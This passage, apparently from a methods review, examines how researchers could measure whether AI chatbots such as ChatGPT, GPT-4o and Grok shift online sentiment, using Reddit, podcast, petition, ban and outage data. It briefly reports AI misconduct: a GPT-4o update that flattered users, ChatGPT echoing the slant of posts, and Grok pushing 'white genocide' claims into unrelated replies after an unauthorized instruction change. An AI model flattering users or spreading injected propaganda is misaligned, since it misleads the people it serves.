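Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7 percent of the total in January 2023 to 3.0 percent in November 2025. Posts about feeling attached to it rose from 0.6 percent to a peak of 3.8 percent in April 2025. Both shares began rising faster at the release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The therapy posts came from 2,052 different users, so a few enthusiasts can't account for the rise.

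To check the bends, Dai and colleagues refitted the lines to 100 random resamples of the posts. The bend at GPT-4o's launch appeared in 79 of them for therapy and 63 for attachment. Resampling can show how much the result depends on chance variation in the posts, but not whether something other than GPT-4o caused the bend.

The date of the bend is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the method can place a bend only at a release date. If the twelve releases had been evenly spaced over the period, a bend with an unrelated cause would still have fallen within about three weeks of a release, on average, and the method would have assigned it to one of those releases.

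OpenAI made other changes that spring. It let people use ChatGPT without an account from 1 April and introduced a memory feature on 29 April, two weeks before GPT-4o. Users might well become more attached to a chatbot that remembers their earlier conversations, whichever model it runs on. New features can also attract different people, and about half of each day's posts came from people who had not posted on the forum before.

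A policy change by the forum's moderators in mid-2024 probably reduced posts about users' own projects. Removing one kind of post raises the share of every other kind, but too little to matter much here. If a tenth of all posts disappeared, a topic with a 1 percent share would rise only to about 1.1 percent.

Dai and colleagues say they are not making formal causal claims, partly because many of the product releases may be related. Even a full interrupted time series analysis could not reliably separate the effects of GPT-4o from those of the memory feature, because OpenAI released them two weeks apart.

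Users' posts support a connection with GPT-4o more directly. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, 1,332 posts in about a week complained about the new model, the loss of the old one or missing conversations. At least 406 of these, or 30 percent, involved emotional engagement. There are also fewer rival explanations than for political sentiment, since events such as elections are unlikely to lead people to write about falling in love with a chatbot.

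Detecting a change can be useful even when its cause is unknown. Dai and colleagues also built a monitoring method that tests for growth in a topic as posts arrive. When run on the historical data, it raised an alert about therapy posts on 29 October 2024, six months before OpenAI withdrew the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. A safety team could have started investigating then, without first proving which feature was responsible.

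### Political slant after ChatGPT

Wang and colleagues studied r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. ChatGPT became available to all its users at once, so the researchers used the same forum a year earlier as the comparison. They measured the change from autumn 2022 to the following winter and subtracted the change between the same seasons starting in autumn 2021. The data cover 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 authors.

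They scored slant from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), using phrases that Democrats or Republicans favoured in Congress in 2021. For example, "gun violence" counts as liberal and "gas prices" as conservative. They sorted authors by the average slant of their posts between 1 June and 1 December 2021.

After ChatGPT's release, the slant of liberal authors' comments moved by −0.0030 relative to the year before, and that of conservative authors' comments by +0.0026. These shifts are less than a tenth of the standard deviation between comments. Wang and colleagues describe them as enough to move a median comment into the most extreme 30 percent on its side. The change in rank is that large because at least half of all comments score zero, so a tiny shift moves a comment past many others.

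To rule out other explanations, Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had launched earlier. Moving the launch back a year gave +0.0033 for liberals and −0.0030 for conservatives, and moving it back six months gave +0.0036 and −0.0020. They take these results as evidence that there was no trend towards polarization before ChatGPT, because both sides appear to move towards the centre.

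Nothing launched on those dates, so the estimates should have been close to zero. Instead, they are about as large as the estimated effect of ChatGPT, but with the opposite sign. The reported standard errors are about 0.0001, so each false effect appears highly statistically significant.

Their published coefficients also show how much slant changed around each date before any subtraction of one year from another:

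| Change around this date | Liberal authors | Conservative authors | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2020 | −0.0003 | −0.0001 | |
| 30 May 2021 | −0.0033 | +0.0018 | Sorting period began on 1 June |
| 30 November 2021 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 | Sorting period ended on 1 December |
| 30 May 2022 | +0.0003 | −0.0002 | |
| 30 November 2022 | −0.0001 | −0.0003 | OpenAI released ChatGPT |

Slant hardly changed on either side when ChatGPT came out. The estimated effect comes almost entirely from the comparison year, when both sides moved towards the centre. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they found a departure from the previous year's pattern, not an absolute divergence. Their interpretation holds only if, without ChatGPT, authors would have moderated in the winter of 2022 as they had in 2021. However, authors did not moderate in the winter of 2020 either.

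### How sorting authors can create a shift

The two large changes in the table coincide with the start and end of the period used to sort the authors. *Regression to the mean* would produce this pattern. Suppose someone with no political leaning complains about gas prices once in October 2021. The study classes this person as conservative. In December the person writes about something else, and their score returns to zero. The conservative group contains many such people, so its average is most conservative during the sorting period and moves towards the centre afterwards. The liberal group's average is likewise most liberal during the sorting period and then moves towards the centre.

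The study compares each author only with their own posts at other times, but this does not rule out regression to the mean, because an author's unusually high or low score tends to return to that author's normal level anyway. Researchers could avoid the problem by sorting authors using posts from before both of the years they compare. Until someone reruns the analysis that way, the polarization result is weak evidence that ChatGPT changed anything.

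The timing also suggests that the effect came from sorting. In a week-by-week analysis, Wang and colleagues found that polarization rose immediately after the launch, when few people had tried ChatGPT. An effect through writing or persuasion should have grown over the winter, whereas sorting should produce an immediate rise because the sorting period ended in the corresponding week of 2021.

Wang and colleagues also argue that the shift was concentrated among people who relied on ChatGPT. Among authors below the 90th percentile for commenting, the shift was −0.0082 for liberals and +0.0072 for conservatives, about four times as large as among more active authors. The less active authors' comments also became about three words longer and more like AI text than in the year before.

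Regression to the mean should also produce a larger shift for these authors, because a few comments show someone's leaning less reliably than a few hundred. Around ChatGPT's release, their slant changed by 0.0002 or less. The length of their comments hardly changed either, and the AI detector rated them slightly more likely to be human-written than in the autumn. The apparent signs of AI use again come from the comparison year. Sorting may explain these too, because a long comment is more likely to contain a partisan phrase. The detector is doubtful anyway, because it gave the median comment only a 16.5 percent chance of being human, although three of the four three-month periods came before ChatGPT.

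Wang and colleagues suggest that the mechanism is flattery, with ChatGPT echoing the post that a person is answering. Replies that they classed as AI-assisted did move further towards the slant of the original post than other replies. But these replies are also longer, and a long reply to a post about gas prices has more chances to mention gas prices. Comparing replies of equal length would help separate the effect of flattery from that of length.

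### Civility and the events of 2022

The evidence that comments became more civil is better. Hostility fell by about 0.004 and toxicity by about 0.002 relative to the previous year, and these changes did happen in the winter of 2022. But the fall in hostility is only about 3 percent of a standard deviation, and the fall in toxicity is less than 1 percent of one and only marginally significant.

Subtracting the previous year removes whatever happens every year, such as holidays. It also removes a steady trend, which would add the same amount to both years. It leaves in everything that happened in only one of them:

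estimate = effect of ChatGPT + other events particular to 2022–23 − events particular to 2021–22

If hostility fell when the midterm campaign ended, comparing with 2021 would not remove that fall from the estimate, because 2021 had no national campaign.

Wang and colleagues tested for an effect of the midterms by moving the launch date in their analysis to election day, 8 November 2022, and excluding data after 30 November. Slant shifted by only −0.0009 for liberals and −0.0004 for conservatives. This is some evidence against the vote having a sudden polarizing effect, but three weeks is too short to rule out a campaign mood that fades over the winter. The shifted-date tests also cover only slant, not hostility, for which the end of a campaign is the more plausible cause.

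Another result shows that the estimates still include the effects of other events in 2022. In the third week after ChatGPT's release, comments briefly became more conservative relative to the year before. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the criminal referral of Donald Trump on 19 December. If comparing with the previous year did not remove the referral's effect, there is no reason to expect that it removed the effect of the midterms.

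Hostility fell by 0.004 to 0.005 among active authors but by only about 0.0015 among less active ones, whom the study considers more likely to use ChatGPT. It also fell in comments that the detector classed as human-written. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI-written comments made other users more civil. The end of a campaign would also explain this pattern, without assuming that a few AI-assisted comments changed the behaviour of a whole forum within three months.

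Repeating the analysis around 30 November 2018 would be a useful further test, because that date also followed midterm elections but came four years before ChatGPT. If hostility fell by a similar amount then, the election campaign would be the better explanation.

Whatever the cause, Wang and colleagues interpret their results as changes in expressed opinion and not in people's beliefs.

### Curiosity communities and 66 placebo dates

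Ibrahim and Zaki asked whether people stopped seeking advice on Reddit once they could ask ChatGPT. They counted posts, which doesn't directly measure sentiment, but they checked their method far more thoroughly than most sentiment studies do.

They compared 26 communities that give practical advice, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, with 90 hobby communities, such as r/knitting. A chatbot can answer a question about tax, but it can't replace a photograph of somebody's new scarf. The comparison covers December to May before the launch and the same months after it, using the equation

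log(1 + posts) = usual level of the community + effect of the month + δ × (advice community after the launch) + error

The month effects remove anything that changed posting equally across Reddit, and δ is the difference-in-differences.

Posts to advice communities rose by 5.1 percent relative to hobby communities, a change that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval excludes any fall larger than 3.4 percent. Earlier studies had reported falls of 25 percent on the programming site Stack Overflow and 8.3 percent in Reddit advice communities. Stack Overflow users may have responded differently, but the Reddit estimate is harder to reconcile with the new one.

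They also studied six communities where people ask questions out of curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive. Posts to these fell by 18.3 percent relative to the hobby communities (p = 0.002). A chatbot can answer this kind of question, so the result looks like a clear effect of ChatGPT.

Ibrahim and Zaki then reran the whole analysis at 66 placebo dates, all early enough that ChatGPT could not have affected the result. These are the results in log points, where −0.20 means a fall of about 18 percent:

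| Communities | Estimate at ChatGPT's launch | Average at placebo dates | Range at placebo dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | +0.050 | −0.004 | −0.133 to +0.093 |
| Curiosity | −0.202 | −0.197 | −0.285 to −0.108 |
| Emotional support | −0.018 | +0.104 | −0.187 to +0.242 |

The curiosity communities had been shrinking by about 18 percent a year for at least five years. All 66 placebo estimates were negative, and the estimate for ChatGPT's launch was almost exactly their average. The low p-value correctly indicated that the fall was too large to be random noise, but it was not evidence about whether ChatGPT caused the fall.

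The placebo estimates in the emotional support row vary too widely to show whether ChatGPT affected those communities. They barely changed relative to hobby communities after the launch, which suggests no effect. But they had usually grown by about 11 percent a year, so subtracting the average trend would suggest that ChatGPT reduced their growth by about that much. For similar reasons, Ibrahim and Zaki do not interpret the difference between advice and support communities. They tried several corrections for its drift, but these left the estimate either biased or too noisy.

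The 66 estimates are also far from independent. Placebo dates a month apart share ten of their twelve months of data, so the estimates contain much less information than 66 separate tests would.

The main comparison ends six months after the launch, when many people had not yet tried a chatbot. In a second comparison using 2024 and 2025, posts to advice communities were up 24 percent relative to posts to hobby communities. Ibrahim and Zaki don't attribute this rise to ChatGPT, because Google made a licensing deal with Reddit and introduced AI summaries in its search results during those years. A longer period gives slow effects time to appear, but it also includes more events that could explain a change.

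### Placebo dates for sentiment

A community's decline can also cause a composition effect in a sentiment series. If curiosity communities are more cheerful than political ones, their decline will lower Reddit's average sentiment year after year, and an analyst who looks only at the months around a launch may attribute the drop to the launch.

Placebo dates can expose such trends in sentiment studies too, but researchers have to shift every step of the analysis along with the launch date. Wang and colleagues moved the launch but kept authors sorted by their posts from 2021, so the timing of the sorting period relative to the launch differed in each test. A placebo launch in November 2019 should use authors sorted by their posts from the second half of 2018, which is the same distance from the launch as in the main analysis. If the sorting creates a false shift, the placebo estimates will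 then show it too, with the same sign.

With enough placebo dates, researchers can also calculate a p-value that doesn't depend on standard errors. If the estimate for the real launch is larger than those for 19 separate placebo dates, the chance of this without an effect is about 1 in 20, provided that the real date was otherwise ordinary. Comparing the six weeks before and after each date would require about four and a half years of earlier data. Using six months on either side would require 19 years, longer than most platforms have existed. The check is therefore practical for sudden changes in tone but much less so for slow persuasion.

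Placebo dates are a fair comparison only if the launch date was otherwise ordinary. When a launch falls three weeks after a national election, most placebo dates can't show how much tone usually changes at that time, because they don't follow an election. Researchers can choose dates three weeks after earlier elections, but there are few of those.

Ibrahim and Zaki also recommend comparing with communities on the same platform that the AI system is unlikely to affect. For political sentiment, such communities are hard to find. Knitting forums on Reddit have the same site rules and software as r/politics, but they don't react to elections the way it does. Other political forums do, but their members can also use ChatGPT. If AI tools edit 6 percent of posts on one forum and 4 percent on the other, and shift each edited post by the same amount, difference-in-differences will detect only a third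 of the effect on the first forum. Places where the AI system became available later, or not at all, would make better comparisons.

### A change that only AI would produce

Researchers can also look for an effect that other events would be unlikely to produce. ChatGPT once used the word "delve" unusually often, and elections and court rulings give people no reason to say it more. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, tested whether people began using such words more often in conversation. The latest version, from 2026, analyses 824,634 podcast episodes.

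The researchers first measured which words ChatGPT prefers by having OpenAI's models edit emails, essays, scientific abstracts and other human writing, then comparing word frequencies before and after editing. They kept only podcasts that a classifier judged to be unscripted, because ChatGPT might have written parts of a scripted one. In unscripted speech, people choose their words as they talk, so a change in those words suggests that the speakers themselves have changed.

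The researchers estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by using a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of other words chosen so that its use closely followed that of "delve" before the launch. ChatGPT uses these other words about as often as people do. From 13 to 18 months after the launch, "delve" appeared in about 44 percent more science and technology podcasts than the synthetic control predicted (95 percent interval 22 to 63 percent). The increase was about 30 percent in education and business podcasts, and sports podcasts showed a slight decrease.

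A single word could become popular for many reasons, so Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis for 3,535 words. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common relative to their synthetic controls, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase". The average increase was largest for the most favoured words and shrank as the researchers included less favoured ones. Any other explanation would have to account for this whole pattern, not just the increase in "delve".

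The study also tested 28 earlier dates, chosen so that the following 18 months ended before ChatGPT's release. The words ChatGPT favours showed almost no change in trend at those dates, with an average of 0.0004 compared with 0.033 at the actual launch. This makes it less likely that ChatGPT had merely adopted words already becoming popular.

A randomized experiment with 496 people supports the proposed mechanism. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 participants noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment shows that people can pick up words from a chatbot within minutes, but not that they keep using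 them for months.

Together, the podcasts and the experiment are stronger evidence for an effect of ChatGPT than the Reddit studies are. How the words spread is still somewhat uncertain, because a podcast host might have learned "delve" from ChatGPT, from an article written with ChatGPT's help, or from another host.

Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and later fell to 15 percent below its synthetic control in science and technology podcasts. By then, people had begun to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models no longer overused it. For the first 18 months, most users were using a single model with a distinctive style. Yakura and colleagues note that attribution is becoming harder as people use more models from more companies.

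Sentiment has no marker of AI influence comparable to the word "delve". It can only become more positive or more negative, and scandals, elections and football results also change it. It is also unclear which way AI should move sentiment, since that depends on the AI tool and the sentiment classifier. Analysing speech instead of posts avoids the problem of AI-edited text, but people also sound angrier on podcasts when the news is bad.

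The closest substitute may be a pattern across topics. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that Gemma made tweets more favourable on five topics, including feminism and climate change, but less favourable to atheism. If posts on a platform shifted in those directions after it adopted Gemma, and in proportion to the previously measured biases, an election would be a less convincing explanation. But six topics are far fewer than 36 words. If each topic were equally likely to shift either way, all six would match the prediction by chance 1 time in 64, and at least five would about 11 percent of the time. News also shifts sentiment on several topics at once, which makes accidental matches more likely. Even a convincing match might show only that Gemma had edited the posts.

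## Staggered rollouts, bans and outages

AI companies sometimes release a system in one country months before releasing it in another. Governments occasionally block a chatbot, and chatbots go offline when servers fail. In each case, some people have an AI system while similar people do not, or the same people lose it for a few hours. A war or a market crash affects the mood of both groups, so an analyst can subtract its effect by comparing them. This is much harder when a company launches a system everywhere at once.

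The comparison is fair only if access differed for reasons unrelated to sentiment. Ideally, access is an instrument, like the variable *Z* in the discussion of constraint-based discovery. This means that access changes how much people use the AI system (*relevance*), affects sentiment only through that use (*exclusion*), and shares no cause with sentiment (*independence*). Data on AI use can confirm relevance, but judging exclusion and independence mostly requires knowing why access differed.

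If all three conditions hold, the effect of AI use is the change in sentiment due to access divided by the change in AI use due to access. For example, if a new writing aid raises the share of AI-edited posts by 5 percentage points and the average tone by 0.005, AI editing raises the tone of an edited post by 0.005/0.05 = 0.10.

### An AI writing tool on Change.org

In 2023 the petition website Change.org added a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that drafts a petition from a short description. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada all had it from 2 October 2023, about eleven weeks before users in Australia. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) used this gap for a difference-in-differences analysis of 279,131 petitions in English, with Australia as the comparison group. They compared those eleven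 weeks with the 65 weeks before the company began testing the tool.

Relevance is not in doubt. Corpus and colleagues built a classifier for text from this particular tool, and estimated that it had written more than half of the petitions by people with access. The petitions changed accordingly:

| | Usual level | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +54 words | 47 to 60 |
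| Median reading level | School grade 8 | +1.5 grades | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| Variety of vocabulary (share of different words in a 50-word passage) | 0.80 | +0.049 | 0.047 to 0.050 |
| Average similarity between petitions (scale from −1 to 1) | 0.24 | +0.056 | 0.049 to 0.063 |
| Petitions with a comment within 30 days | About 35% | −2.5 points | −6.4 to +1.3 |

Independent raters scored petitions written with access to AI nearly a standard deviation higher on both writing quality and persuasiveness. Yet these petitions were no more likely to get a comment or ten signatures. Corpus and colleagues suggest that the petitions may have lacked local substance, that readers may have suspected AI use, or that writers may have promoted their petitions less because the text felt less like their own.

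Among people who wrote one petition before they had the tool and another afterwards, the second was 39 percent longer, compared with 6 or 7 percent for people whose access did not change. A change in who wrote petitions therefore does not explain the longer text. The same data are less informative about whether the tool hurt petitions. The odds of getting a comment fell by 25 percent between the first and second petitions of people who gained access, but they fell by 34 percent for people who had the tool both times.

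Relying on Australia alone is risky, because anything peculiar to Australia that autumn would distort the estimate. New Zealand and India also received the tool late, but their petitions had followed different trends. Corpus and colleagues therefore added them through a synthetic control, here a weighted average of countries without the tool. The analyst chooses weights *w*ⱼ that are not negative and add up to 1, so as to minimize the squared gap before the launch:

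Σ over days before launch of [*Y*(treated, *t*) − Σ *w*ⱼ*Y*(country *j*, *t*)]²

The gap after the launch is the estimated effect. Here is an invented example with average tone:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the tool | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Country A, without it | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Country B, without it | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
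| 60% of A plus 40% of B | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The synthetic control gives an effect of −0.03. Difference-in-differences would give −0.01 with country A as the comparison and −0.06 with country B. In practice, three months of history is far too short, because the weights can fit it by chance.

Analysts usually test a synthetic control result by pretending that each untreated country received the tool and checking whether its gap is as large as the treated country's. With only three untreated countries, the p-value cannot fall below 0.25. Still, Corpus and colleagues' synthetic control results were consistent with their main results.

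The researchers confirmed the launch dates with Change.org's staff but do not explain why Australia, New Zealand and India got the tool later. If the company started with its largest markets, the comparison still holds, because constant differences between countries cancel out. If it started where enthusiasm for AI was growing fastest, the independence assumption would fail. The evidence is against this, because before the tool arrived, petitions in Australia and the other three countries had followed parallel trends and showed similar levels of AI use.

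Hardly any news event could add 54 words to the median petition in three countries and leave Australia unaffected. News could much more easily distort an estimate of the AI tool's effect on tone. The war in Gaza began on 7 October, five days after the full launch, and people in all four countries reacted to it, though perhaps not equally strongly. A week later, Australians voted in a divisive referendum on an Indigenous advisory body. If the referendum made Australian petitions angrier, subtracting Australia's change would make the tool appear to have calmed petitions elsewhere. Corpus and colleagues describe how the petitions' sentiment changed but did not estimate the tool's effect on it.

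### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On Friday 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a block on ChatGPT over how OpenAI handled personal data. The block began the next day and lasted four weeks. The decision was plausibly independent of the mood of Italian posts, because the regulator's privacy concerns had little to do with it.

Several teams used the ban to study software developers, whose daily work is visible on the code-sharing site GitHub. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported within weeks that output had halved for two business days. Their larger replacement paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found no overall fall. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 developers for four months and found that output fell overall.

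| | Comparison countries | Period | Result for Italian developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Austria, France | Two business days before and after | Software releases fell by about 50% |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and after | No overall change in output; less experienced developers produced more |
| Bonabi and colleagues | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Productivity fell by 6.4%, with the largest losses for less experienced developers |

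Publication of a finished version was the only one of four measures that halved, and it did so only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation. About 2.4 percent of these developers published a finished version on a typical day, so the fall was 1.2 percentage points. The other three measures did not change significantly.

The two later papers contradict each other about inexperienced developers, although both study the same ban on the same website. Bonabi and colleagues think four days is too short, because software work runs in cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. The papers also measure output differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a developer did any productive work on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues combined new projects, code changes and proposed changes. A sentiment study would involve at least as many choices of period and measure,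 so a clean source of variation would not guarantee a clear answer.

*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) makes a closer comparison, between Italian financial analysts and foreign analysts who covered the same firm, so news about the firm reached both. During the ban, the Italian analysts used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts. A similar study of sentiment could compare Italians with foreigners commenting in the same discussion, if researchers could tell where the commenters lived.

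None of these studies measured political or public sentiment, and the ban would be a weaker instrument for sentiment. The ban was itself news, and Italian developers complained about it online. Anger at the ban affects sentiment by a route other than reduced ChatGPT use, so the exclusion restriction fails. Removing posts that mention AI or the regulator would help, but frustrated users may also be ruder in posts about other topics.

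### People who get around a ban

Many Italians kept using ChatGPT during the ban. A *virtual private network* (VPN) can make a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated how much the ban increased interest in VPNs by comparing Italy with synthetic controls built from other EU countries. On the first working day after the ban began, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on a scale from 0 to 100. Over that week, about 9 percent more people than expected connected to the anonymity network Tor through its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block. Developers could also switch to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology and was not banned.

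People evade bans often enough that legal access can be a poor measure of actual use. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) trained a classifier to recognise scientific abstracts that ChatGPT had polished, and found more ChatGPT use in countries where it is prohibited.

When people get around a ban, its estimated effect shrinks. Suppose ChatGPT had the same effect as the earlier writing aid, which edited 5 percent of posts and moved the average tone by 0.005. A ban that everyone obeyed would reverse that whole shift. If half of the affected users kept using ChatGPT through a VPN, the change would be only 0.0025, and detecting it would take four times as much data.

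Four weeks would be too short in either case. Suppose the daily averages in Italy and one comparison country vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. With 28 days of ban and 84 days before it, the standard error of a difference-in-differences estimate is about 0.006, which is larger than the effect of a perfectly enforced ban. The share of posts edited by ChatGPT was probably well below 5 percent anyway in April 2023, four months after its launch.

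If analysts know how much the ban reduced AI use, they can correct for circumvention by dividing the ban's estimated effect on sentiment by that reduction, as in instrumental variable estimation. The result applies only to people who stopped using AI because of the ban. The most committed users are the most likely to get a VPN, and the estimate doesn't measure how ChatGPT affects those who do.

### Google's AI Overviews

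Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results and link to their sources. Google launched them for all US users in May 2024 and in six more countries on 15 August. Google excludes sexually explicit material from their sources, so the summaries can link to most Reddit communities but not to adult ones, which still appear in ordinary results.

Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, used this rule to compare 70,683 general communities with 34,329 adult ones from January 2024 to July 2025:

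| Average comments per day | Before 15 August 2024 | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General communities | 105.4 | 114.5 | +9.2 |
| Adult communities | 32.3 | 28.8 | −3.4 |

The difference is 12.6 comments a day, or 12.0 percent of the general communities' earlier average. The number of people commenting rose by 12.4 percent. Gains were more than twice as large in communities built on opinions, advice and personal experience as in those that mainly share facts. Zhang and colleagues argue that a summary can replace reading factual content, but a summary of a discussion makes people curious to read it.

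The size of the estimate depends on how the two groups would have changed otherwise. Zhang and colleagues assume that both would have gained or lost the same *number* of comments. If both would instead have changed by the same *percentage*, the same averages imply a 22 percent rise, because 3.4 comments is a much larger share of 32 than of 105.

The greater worry is independence, because a community's subject determines both whether Google may cite it and which events its members discuss. The 2024 US presidential election fell in the later period and probably added many comments to political communities but few to pornographic ones. Zhang and colleagues report that the two groups moved in parallel before August 2024, but that cannot rule out a later event that affected only one group. Repeating the analysis without political and news communities would be a useful check.

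The study counts comments and does not score their tone, but it still matters for sentiment series. If newcomers write the additional comments, those comments make up about 11 percent of the new total. If their average tone is 0.10 lower than that of established users' comments, the community's average falls by 0.011. A deployment on Google could therefore shift a Reddit sentiment series even if it changed no posts and no one's opinion.

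Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions, because Google had not yet made AI Overviews standard in Germany or France. Visits from search engines to the English articles fell by 5.45 percent relative to the German versions and 4.82 percent relative to the French ones. Worldwide news sends readers to every language version of an article, so comparing versions removes much of its effect.

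Language is only a rough guide to location, though, since about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If only Americans had seen AI Overviews, an overall fall of 5.45 percent would mean a fall of about 14 percent among them. Even in the United States, Google showed summaries for only some searches. In a randomized experiment described by ProMarket, showing a summary cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8 percent. This supports the direction of the Wikipedia result and suggests how much partial exposure can dilute it. After a launch in one English-speaking country, an English-language sentiment series would also mix people who were exposed with people who weren't.

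### Outages

An unplanned outage is informative because nobody can prepare for it and little else changes in the same hour. An election campaign that has been worsening the public mood for weeks affects sentiment just as much ten minutes before a server fails as ten minutes after. Outages also recur, so an analyst can check whether sentiment responds each time, which is impossible with a single launch.

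Finance researchers have used ChatGPT outages to study its effect on trading. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found that stock trading fell while ChatGPT was down, especially in firms that had just released news. This pattern fits the idea that investors use ChatGPT to interpret company news. SMU, the Singapore university where the study began, puts the fall at roughly 6 percent across eight major outages in 2023. In *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, Xiaoxue He (2026) used 21 full outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024 to study whether AI tools lead individual investors to trade alike.

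Tone is harder to study this way. Suppose that during an outage the average tone typically differs from its forecast by 0.02 for unrelated reasons. With 21 outages, an analyst could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.012 or more. Detecting the writing aid's effect of 0.005 would take about 125 outages, even if every outage stopped all use of it. Outages are also better suited to studying AI-edited wording than persuasion, because the wording disappears as soon as the tool does, while someone whom a chatbot persuaded last month stays persuaded when it is offline.

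Some outages fail the independence condition. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for ChatGPT* (2025) attributes a 91-minute failure on 19 February 2025 to a misconfigured internal experiment, which is close to ideal. But OpenAI's *Issues with new sign ups* reports that a disruption from 30 March to 1 April followed a surge in demand for a new feature. Excitement about that feature could have both overloaded the service and made posts more cheerful. A breaking news story could also overload a chatbot and change sentiment, so analysts should check the cause of each outage before including it.

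Outages are also news events themselves. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is back following global outage* (2025) reported that ChatGPT was down for more than ten hours on 10 June 2025, so users had plenty of time to post complaints. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a qualitative working paper on Reddit discussions of the December 2024 outage, describes emotional attachment and practical dependence among users. An analyst of political sentiment would have to remove such posts about the outage. The first minutes of an outage are the most useful, before people realise that the failure is widespread and start posting about it.

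### Grok and South Africa

On 14 May 2025, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. Its developer, xAI, said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorization. The change affected what Grok said but, at least at first, not why people called on it. Researchers could compare how threads continued after Grok's replies in the hours before and after the change.

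Any analysis of the Grok incident would have to stop at the point when word spread, because people then began tagging Grok to see the malfunction for themselves. The incident would also be a poor test of whether Grok changed attitudes to South Africa. The United States had admitted a first group of white South African refugees two days earlier, and the resulting argument could have influenced both the person who changed the instructions and what users posted. It would be safer to measure the tone of threads about sport or television.

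No published study seems to have used the incident to measure an effect on sentiment, although the datasets from Bobek et al. and Migliarini et al. both cover that day. A platform-wide average would probably not show an effect, because few people see a typical Grok reply.

### Adding access to a causal graph

Analysts can include rollouts, bans and outages in causal discovery as outside variables. For outages, the variable could be the share of each hour in which the chatbot was down. The analyst would forbid arrows in the causal graph from sentiment to this variable and, for failures with a purely technical cause, from news as well. If sentiment then changes with outages, and outages affect sentiment only through AI use, AI use must affect sentiment.

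The analyst has to supply that last assumption. The instrumental variable formula then gives the size of the effect, but it becomes unreliable if the outage barely changed AI use, because dividing by a number close to zero turns small errors into large ones.

For a staggered rollout, J-PCMCI+ could pool the series from several countries, with indicators for each day and each country. With linear effects, this is essentially difference-in-differences, so the algorithm adds little to the estimate of how access affected tone. It could help explain how the effect arose, for instance by testing whether access still predicts tone once the share of AI-edited posts and the share of newcomers are held fixed.

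Outside researchers lack most of the data needed to measure how AI rollouts, bans and outages affect public sentiment. AI companies would need to publish hourly use by country, the share of requests that failed in each outage, and the dates and reasons for each stage of a rollout. Platforms would need to publish how many posts their own writing tools had drafted, how many people saw each AI reply, and when they changed a model or its instructions. Hourly totals would be enough for most of this, so companies would not have to release anyone's conversations.

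Change.org may have data from a randomized experiment, which would be better evidence than a staggered rollout. It tested its writing tool on some users from April to September 2023. Corpus and colleagues had to discard those 26 weeks, with 82,504 petitions, because they did not know who had access. If the company chose those users at random, as companies usually do in such tests, researchers could use its records to compare people with and without access in the same country and week, instead of relying on a comparison with Australia.

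## Randomized experiments and the size of effect to expect

If Change.org did choose its test users at random, an election or a war would on average have affected petition writers with the AI tool as much as those without it. The same is true of any randomized experiment, so the difference between the two groups' average opinions estimates the AI system's average effect. The confidence interval allows for chance differences between the groups. Researchers therefore don't have to record the news or know which events mattered.

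### What random assignment leaves open

Most experiments treat a few thousand strangers, so they can't show what happens when opinions spread between people. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) makes this point about experiments that changed some people's social media feeds, because what the participants saw still depended largely on people with the ordinary feed. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes two such experiments on Facebook and Instagram. One showed people less from politically like-minded sources and the other showed them fewer reshared posts, but neither made attitudes less polarized. The result might differ if the platforms changed everyone's feed, because people would also write and share different posts.

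Experiments are also short. Eight weeks is too little time to observe persuasion that takes years, or to learn what happens once people rely on a chatbot for most of their news. Participants also choose to take part, usually for money, and may use a chatbot differently when they aren't paid.

An experiment can show that a chatbot influences opinion, but it can't by itself show that a particular launch caused a past shift in a sentiment series.

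### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

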